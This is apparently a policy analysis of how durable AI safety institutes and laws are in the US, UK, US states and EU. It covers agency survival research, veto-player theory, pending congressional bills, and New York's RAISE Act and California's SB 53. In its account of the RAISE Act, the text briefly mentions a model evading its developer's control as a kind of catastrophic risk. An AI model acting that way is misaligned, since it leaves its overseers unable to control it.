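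Outsiders can see less of what the US government learns about American models. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing concern about the secrecy of the administration's AI security framework and British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 gave the US government earlier access to models, but that access does not by itself inform the public. Decisions about access also moved to officials above the testers. The request to withhold models from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House.

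| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, under Sunak | November 2023, under Biden |
| Legal basis at founding | Ministerial decision | Commerce Department decision |
| Renamed | February 2025, under Starmer | June 2025, under Trump |
| Parent body | Science department, then apparently the Cabinet Office | NIST |
| Access to models | Voluntary, with an interruption in autumn 2026 | Voluntary agreements since August 2024 |
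| Main change in tasks | Bias dropped, criminal misuse added | Narrower focus on national security, rival countries' models added |

The American institute is better placed than UK AISI to get access to models, even though its formal powers are no greater. Companies know that the US government can threaten them with export controls. UK AISI has more money and more freedom to publish, but it has to persuade foreign companies to cooperate.

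Neither institute is independent of ministers or the president, who choose its leaders and can change its tasks at will. Independence from the companies is also a concern. Few people have the necessary expertise, UK AISI recruits largely from this small pool, and many people in it move between government and industry. For example, Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a senior job at Anthropic in 2026 while he was chair of ARIA. He resigned from ARIA after the chair of the Commons science committee objected to the conflict of interest.

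### How often governments close agencies

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) gave some support to the old belief that government agencies rarely disappear. It found that 148 (85%) of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, came to the opposite conclusion. He found that 62% of federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were in more danger when people who had not created them came to power. The two studies differ partly because Kaufman began with organisations that were already established in 1923, so he missed many that had died young.

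Lewis's percentage is not a hazard rate, because an agency founded in 1990 had much less time to die than one founded in 1950. A rough conversion is possible if the government founded agencies at an even pace over T = 51 years and each faced the same hazard h in every year. The share still alive at the end is then

(1 − e^(−hT)) / hT

This equals 38% when h is about 4.7% a year. At that rate, half of all agencies would be gone after 15 years, but 87% would survive their first three. Two agencies whose chances of survival are independent would both survive three years about 75% of the time, so the survival of UK AISI and CAISI up to late 2026 is unremarkable. It is a little more impressive because both went through a change of governing party, but it is almost no evidence of whether they will exist in 2040.

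Programmes show a similar pattern. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked spending on every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003. Programmes were more likely to end or have their budgets shrink when the balance of parties in Congress moved away from what it had been when Congress created them. Measuring survival and spending would still miss some losses at a testing institute, which can lose access to a model or permission to publish while its budget stays the same.

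The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows how quickly a new majority in Congress can end a body that looks well protected. Congress created OTA by statute in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and the office produced about 750 reports. In November 1994, Republicans won the Senate and, for the first time in 40 years, the House, after promising to cut Congress's own staff and spending. Although Bill Clinton remained president, they removed OTA's funding, about $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

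Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the office still exists in law, but it has no staff or money. A later Congress could revive it with a line in a spending bill. The House has considered doing so, but no Congress has done it in three decades. Closing the office was much easier than reopening it would have been, partly because its experts found other jobs.

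### Why the testing institutes survived

Legal protection can't explain why the testing institutes survived and OTA did not, because OTA had a statute and a bipartisan board and the institutes had neither. Usefulness to the people who had just taken power seems to have mattered more. OTA offered long, balanced studies to a majority that already knew what it wanted to cut. CAISI could examine Chinese models and give the industry a single contact in Washington, both of which suited Trump. UK AISI gave Burnham expertise that few other governments have, in time for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

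The companies also wanted the institutes to continue. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, urged Congress to make the American institute permanent. The institute gave the companies free, skilled testing and a government body that understood their products but could not fine them. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which dated from the same week as the institute, never had this kind of support.

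Weakness probably helped both institutes survive, because a body that cannot block a release gives companies and deregulating politicians little reason to attack it. Legal powers would have given UK AISI a stronger claim to see Mythos 5.1, but if weakness did help, they would also give it enemies, and OTA's fate suggests that a statute offers limited protection against them. However, two institutes are too few to establish that weakness was the reason, and many regulators with real powers have lasted for decades.

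The institutes kept their technical staff and, for most of the time, their working relationships with developers. Both are hard to rebuild, and a new minister gains little by getting rid of them. The institutes lost things a minister could change with an announcement, such as the word "safety" and the British work on bias. The American institute largely replaced joint publications about American models with publications about Chinese ones. Early access, which matters most for catching a dangerous model before its release, turned out to depend on a request from one White House office. Counting the agencies that still existed in September 2026 would not have shown any of these changes.

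## Passing and repealing AI safety laws

Putting AI safety rules in a statute would prevent a president from cancelling them with a signature, as presidents can with executive orders. By December 2026, however, neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier models. The many bills in Congress lacked the votes to pass, and Starmer's government never introduced one, although it had the votes to pass it.

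### Why laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) explained policy stability by looking at the people and bodies that must agree to a change. These veto players act at the veto points of a political system. Policy is most stable when many veto players want very different things. A second legislative chamber that wants the same things as the first adds no obstacle.

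An example shows why the same players protect a law after it passes. Suppose AI policy lies on a scale from 0 (no federal rules) to 10 (very strict rules). Each player accepts any proposal closer to their preferred point than current policy is. If current policy is q, a player who prefers p accepts anything between q and 2p − q.

Suppose the House majority prefers a strictness of 8, the president prefers 3, and the senator whose vote is the last needed to pass a stricter law prefers 4. If current law is at 0, the House would accept a law anywhere on the scale, the senator would accept one up to 8, and the president would accept one up to 6. Congress can therefore enact a law at about 6.

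Later, a new House majority and a new president both prefer 2. They also need a large Senate majority, but the last vote now has to come from the stricter side of the chamber, for instance from a senator who prefers 5. With policy at 6, that senator accepts only proposals between 4 and 6. The new government can weaken the law to 4 but cannot repeal it. In a system with one veto player, a government that preferred 8 would have moved policy to 8, and a successor that preferred 2 would have moved it to 2.

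The example leaves out bargaining across issues, in which a senator accepts an AI law they dislike in return for a farm law they want. It also assumes that policy changes only when the law does.

### The votes in the new Congress

From January 2027 the Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, counting two independents who caucus with them, and at least 260 in the House. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) gave a slightly lower count before later results came in. Louisiana will fill the final two House seats on 12 December, and both districts heavily favour Republicans, according to Political Wire's *Final Two House Races to Be Decided December 12* (2026).

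| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

The Constitution requires a two-thirds vote to override a veto. The 60 votes needed to move to a final vote on legislation (PolitiFact, *The 119th Congress*) are only a Senate rule. If every Democrat votes for an AI safety bill, it needs four of the 44 Republican senators to pass, but 11 to override a veto. In the House, an override would take about one Republican in six. Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes that presidents returned to it, so a bill that Trump firmly opposes will probably fail despite the size of the Democratic victory.

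Finding four Republican senators looks much easier. In September 2026 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Another Republican, John Kennedy, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch". Neither bill had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. In the House, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

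Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, so they can block a bill that most members support. From January those leaders will be Democrats, which may matter more for AI policy than the exact number of seats. The change will also delay legislation, because every unfinished bill dies when the old Congress ends on 3 January and its sponsors have to start again.

Congress can avoid the 60-vote requirement for some budget measures through a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but most safety rules have too little to do with taxes or spending to qualify. Sponsors can also attach a policy to a bill that Congress feels it must pass. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act both became law inside annual defence bills. Trump vetoed the first of those bills for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him,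 the only override of his first term. An AI safety measure could survive a veto the same way, since many Republicans who would not defy Trump over AI might do so over military pay.

A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote requirement, as earlier majorities did for most nominees in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. The Democrats would gain little from this while Trump can veto their bills. A party that won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 would gain much more, but its successors could then repeal its laws by a simple majority too. Much of an American statute's protection from repeal therefore depends on a rule that 51 senators can change.

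### Three proposals for a federal law

The proposals before Congress became stronger during 2026. In June, a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three main proposals in early December would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office. The bill would have required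 all of these developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a published safety framework and an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes a revised version of the bill with more powers. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest companies, and developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a company to correct a problem or pause a model. Trahan wrote that requirements like those in the July bill had once seemed the most that a Republican Congress would accept. The revision shows how an election can change a proposal before the new members take their seats.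 But Obernolte, the earlier version's Republican sponsor, has not joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Without a Republican sponsor, the bill will find it harder to win the four Republican senators it needs.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Under the act, release approval would rely on testing by independent organisations. Schiff had argued in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions, and that only legislation could impose them on every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

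Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah backs the SAFE AI Act with Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November, and Maloy said the bill would give companies clear rules and have outsiders check their work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, government staff would test models inside the companies, both before internal use and before release.

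| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent evaluators | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |
| Main power over models | Order corrections or a pause | Approve or refuse release | Set safety standards and block release |

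Without authority from Congress, a president cannot require a licence, fine a company for refusing a test or give an injured person a new right to sue. The MONITOR Act would create the licence requirement. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the act would matter most under a later president who wanted to stop reviewing models. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators access that a company could not withdraw.

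The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and liability to third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could, in practice, use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The statute would secure the powers, but a president who disliked them could choose CAISI officials who never used them.

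### Whether the new Congress will pass a strong law

Hashim and colleagues call the new bills an "immensely positive sign" because politicians who had said only that something must be done about AI now have serious legal text. They do not predict that a strong law will pass, and they concede that one Republican backer is only a start.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many newly elected members of Congress want heavy regulation, but their bills must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance to pass a modest law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

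The votes support Londono's point about the veto. His forecast is weaker if Trump's position has changed, and some evidence suggests it has. In September the White House and leading companies agreed on an accord that included external audits and board oversight. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) says the accord relied on company promises but left room for later legislation. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A bill making such audits compulsory would be close to what Trump already demands. A law on audits and review before release therefore looks possible in 2027 or 2028, but limits on the growth of capabilities look unlikely as long as he can veto them.

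Campaigners could then face a choice between a weak law and no law. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, arguing that voluntary transparency covers only what companies allow. The following month, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation later.

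The example of the 0-to-10 line shows how that could happen. With no law in force, the senator who prefers 4 would accept anything up to 8, and a future president who wanted strict rules would sign a law that strict. If Congress had already passed a law at 3, the same senator would accept at most 5. The weak law would have removed the senator's main reason to accept a strict one, which was that the alternative was no law at all.

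A weak law can be followed by a stronger one. The Clean Air Act of 1963 mostly paid for research and helped the states, but Congress turned it into a strong regulatory law in 1970. By then, public concern about pollution had grown and officials had learned more about the problem. A weak AI law would do less harm if it produced evidence that a stronger one was needed, as compulsory incident reports might, and more harm if it took away powers the government already had.

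### Why a large British majority passed nothing

In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party then won a majority large enough to pass it. Hardly anyone outside the government could have blocked the legislation. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it does not reject promises from a winning party's manifesto.

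The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the UK government's legislative plans, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but the accompanying list of about 40 bills included no bill to impose them. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate in 2025 to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this would take at least another year. On 18 September 2026 it reported that a later plan for a law on testing models before release had lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister.

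Ministerial turnover explains only part of the bill's delay. It cannot explain the first two delays, which happened under Kyle, who had made the promise himself. In September 2025, Starmer moved Kyle to another department, replaced him with Liz Kendall and changed the AI minister in the same reshuffle. The new ministers had not personally made the promise.

The department also had limited capacity. In the spring of 2025 it was struggling to pass a data bill, which the Lords repeatedly sent back because they wanted more protection for artists whose work AI companies used. Ministers then decided to address copyright in the safety bill too. A law about a handful of developers would have had few organised opponents in Britain, but one that also settled copyright had to satisfy both the music industry and technology companies.

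Britain's relations with Washington are the explanation that best fits the timing of the first delay. The bill was delayed within weeks of Trump's return, when the British government wanted a trade deal and American investment, and nearly all the companies the bill would have regulated were American. But those relations cannot fully explain the delays, each of which pushed the bill into a period with a new obstacle. A British testing law should have been easier to defend once Trump had ordered his own review of frontier models in June 2026, but by then Labour was busy replacing its leader.

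Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A good argument for this order is that a British law has limited force against companies that can release their models elsewhere. But the next general election must take place by August 2029. If talks take up 2027 and officials then need a year to draft a bill, Parliament would have little time to pass it before the campaign, and a new government would inherit a law that companies had barely begun to follow.

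However, the shortage of parliamentary time would give such an act some protection. To repeal it, a new government would have to take time from another bill. That may be enough to deter a government that only mildly dislikes the act, but not one that promised in its manifesto to repeal it.

### How often Congress changes or repeals laws

Congress amends major laws much more often than it repeals them. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) followed important American laws until Congress first amended them significantly. It found that how long a law went without such an amendment depended on the politics of the year it passed as well as on later politics. Laws passed under divided government tended to be amended sooner.

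Divided government had the opposite effect on executive orders in Thrower's study. This may be because a president can write a moderate order alone, whereas a divided Congress often passes a law by leaving disputed questions open, and later members have to return to them. Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a divided government, so it would probably change early. The change could strengthen it, as happened with the Clean Air Act.

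Repeal depends more on the party in power. Ragusa (2010), in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy*, studied repeals of landmark laws between 1951 and 2006. In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), he and Nathaniel Birkhead extended the work back to 1877. They found that repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently regained power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 fit this description well. An AI law may therefore be most at risk when its opponents win after several defeats in a row, possibly long after it passed.

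Even a determined majority can fail to repeal a law. Republicans had promised for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, and in 2017 they held the presidency and both chambers. By then, millions of people had insurance through the law. Republicans used reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote requirement, but three of their senators voted against the final attempt, which failed 49 to 51. Later that year, Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero but left most of the law in place.

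An AI safety law would have no comparable group of beneficiaries, because people know when they have health insurance but can't identify a disaster that a safety test prevented. Auditing firms would gain from such a law, and so might large developers that had already paid to comply, but neither is likely to win the kind of public support that saved the Affordable Care Act.

The veto points that make a law hard to repeal also make it hard to renew if it has an expiry date. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks, had wide support. It still lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. Sponsors of an AI bill may have to offer an expiry date to win votes from cautious legislators. To renew the law, they would then again need a majority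 in both chambers and a willing president by that date.

### Undoing a law without repealing it

A government that lacks the votes to repeal an AI safety law can still weaken it in other ways, such as by having Congress refuse to fund enforcement. Since late 2014, Congress's annual spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using money to interfere with state medical cannabis programmes, although possession remains illegal under federal law. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from testing models while the legal duty to submit them remained. Because the government needs new spending laws every year, opponents of an AI safety law would have an annual chance to demand such a clause.

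The president can leave important posts empty or fill them with opponents of the law. In January 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. For most of that year the board had too few members to decide cases. All three AI proposals would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary the president can dismiss. A Democratic Senate can refuse to confirm a hostile nominee, but it can't make the president nominate a better one.

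Regulations are also easier to remove than the statute behind them. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities if the president agrees, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. Republicans cancelled 14 of the Obama administration's regulations this way in early 2017. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay makes this a particular risk. If Congress passed the act in late 2027, the first standards might arrive in mid-2029, under a new president.

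A president can leave a law unenforced without a vote in Congress. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The vote was 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, even though it was about national security, and he extended the instruction several times until a deal to transfer the American business closed a year later.

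The Treasury similarly cut back a reporting duty. The Corporate Transparency Act required most companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Congress had passed it over Trump's veto, in the same defence bill as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies, leaving the duty in force only for some foreign ones.

Courts offer limited help when an agency doesn't enforce a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review such decisions. An unenforced law can still influence companies that think a later government might enforce it. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost a month after Trump first gave instructions not to enforce the ban, presumably because the penalties were enormous and a future attorney general might have pursued them.

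Many provisions of British laws take effect only when a minister makes an order to bring them into force, so ministers can block a provision by never making the order. In 2013 Parliament passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act, which would have made newspapers outside an approved regulator pay the legal costs of people who sued them. Ministers never brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A British bill on frontier models would be harder to block this way if it set its own start date.

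The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would be the hardest part for a hostile president to neutralise, because injured people would bring the cases and courts would decide them. The rules would work even if CAISI had no staff. But a developer could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster.

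## State, European and international rules

Trump ended the federal reporting duty for frontier models in January 2025. Eight months later California passed a law creating a similar duty for models above Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models took effect in the same period. A national government that loses interest in AI safety cannot cancel such rules by itself. It can still sue, withhold money, bargain or stay away from negotiations, but these methods work much better against some kinds of rule than others.

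### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to get an independent audit every year, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that its rules applied based on a model's size and cost, not on whether the model was used in risky settings. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not done so for more than four decades.

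Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the approach they proposed, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the means to check. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this approach, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto.

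California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. Every developer above the law's computing threshold has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

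California's AI safety law does not require an outside audit. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. A follow-up article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), reported that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects when they report a danger.

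New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to officials. The public will not see these reports, because they are exempt from New York's public records law.

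New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is far smaller for the leading developers. The fines will therefore deter little by themselves, though a published framework that a company ignored could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

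Enforcement is only starting. The new state office in charge got its first full-time employee in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Attorney General Letitia James announced her own AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

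### Why governors matter

State policy depends on governors much as federal policy depends on presidents. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had fines ten times as high as the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, after she negotiated them down. In California, Newsom kept signing some AI bills and vetoing others until the end of his time in office, and WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists his decisions up to his last deadline, on 30 September.

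Term limits kept Newsom from running again, and his successor takes office on 4 January 2027, the day California's legislature begins the main part of its session. In December state senator Josh Becker proposed a stronger bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would add transparency duties for frontier developers and limit organisations' use of computing resources, according to White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Whether it becomes law may depend on the new governor, who has never had to decide on a frontier AI bill.

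California's new governor could not repeal SB 53 without the legislature, but will control the emergency services office that receives the incident reports. The attorney general, who enforces the law, is elected separately, so an unsympathetic governor cannot direct both that office and the official who sues over missing reports. Federal law lacks this protection.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

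Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. To fit the Senate's rules for such bills, Republican Senator Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition of funding from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme for extending broadband.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, objected in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the draft offered only $500 million in new money but would force every state in the programme to stop regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed again.

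Trump then tried to do it himself. His order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had five main parts:

| Agency | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws |
| Commerce Department | Deny states on the list any broadband money not needed for building networks |
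| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs |

Most of this stalled. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation's blog. The Commerce Department still had not published its list in late June. In February, two Republican members of Congress had asked the department to include the RAISE Act on that list, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported.

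The funding condition also stalled. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported in March that officials had delayed guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might not get their share. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance on 30 September. States cannot be sure of keeping their money, which may have discouraged some legislators, but California and New York kept their laws.

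The FCC's task was the part of the order that most threatened frontier safety laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist mainly of disclosure duties. But the FCC was supposed to wait for the Commerce Department's list. The FTC did publish a draft statement in July. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), under that draft a company might be breaking federal consumer law if it changes its model's outputs to satisfy a state law without clearly telling customers. That theory hardly applies to a duty to report an accident.

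Even supporters of preemption doubt that a president can achieve it alone. The WLF article supports a national standard but concludes that only Congress can override state laws broadly. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither Trump nor the FTC has that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The lawsuits achieved more. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, which regulated AI in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. This was the first time the federal government had joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to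 prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. In May the governor signed a much narrower replacement, before any judge had decided whether the original was constitutional. A lawsuit can therefore weaken a state law without winning if the state already has doubts about the law. Colorado's legislature had shown such doubts by postponing the act the year before.

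In August the department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the equal-protection argument would not fit those laws. A challenge would more likely claim that they force companies to speak or burden trade between states, and the outcome of either claim is harder to predict.

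Informal pressure can work too, at least within the president's party. In February 2026 the White House told Republican leaders in Utah's senate that it opposed a transparency bill for frontier developers sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the bill died. Fiefia was still debating preemption with an industry representative and EPIC's director in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

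The three states with frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors, who have little to lose by defying Trump. States might be less able to make up for weak federal rules under a Democratic president who wanted fewer rules, because those governors would then face pressure from their own party.

A new federal statute threatens state laws more than any of these methods do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The revised bill proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it is more protective than the federal one. A later Congress could amend the act to bar states from going beyond the federal rules.

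States would probably keep their ordinary consumer laws in either case, since the July bill left generally applicable law alone. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, they alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Such cases don't require an AI statute, but they come after the product is in use.

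The federal government is hostile to state rules but still scrutinizes AI companies. In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But a president can end such scrutiny at will, whereas SB 53 is still in force almost a year after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. State laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act preserve access to information, but neither of these two lets officials test a model themselves or block its release.

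### Why one election cannot repeal the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It is a regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without national legislation. The European Commission must propose any repeal or amendment, which then needs the approval of a majority of the European Parliament and at least 15 national governments representing 65% of the EU's population.

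A change of government in one EU country changes one vote among 27. Even Germany, the largest member, has only about 19% of the EU's population. National elections fall in different years, and the next European Parliament election is not until 2029, so opposition to the AI Act would have to spread across many countries and last in order to change it. In Tsebelis's terms, the EU has many veto players, and most do not change at the same time.

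The act's duties on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, took effect in August 2025. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

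The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2026. It can now also demand information, evaluate a model and, as a last resort, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

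| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
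| Enforcer | Elected attorney general | Elected attorney general and a state office | European Commission |

### How the EU act changed anyway

Before the EU's AI Act passed, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken its rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 they proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise put the heaviest ones only on the most capable models.

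Pressure returned after the act became law. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration complained that European digital rules treated American companies unfairly, and Trump threatened tariffs in response. In November the French and German governments called for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. The Commission proposed a longer delay the next day.

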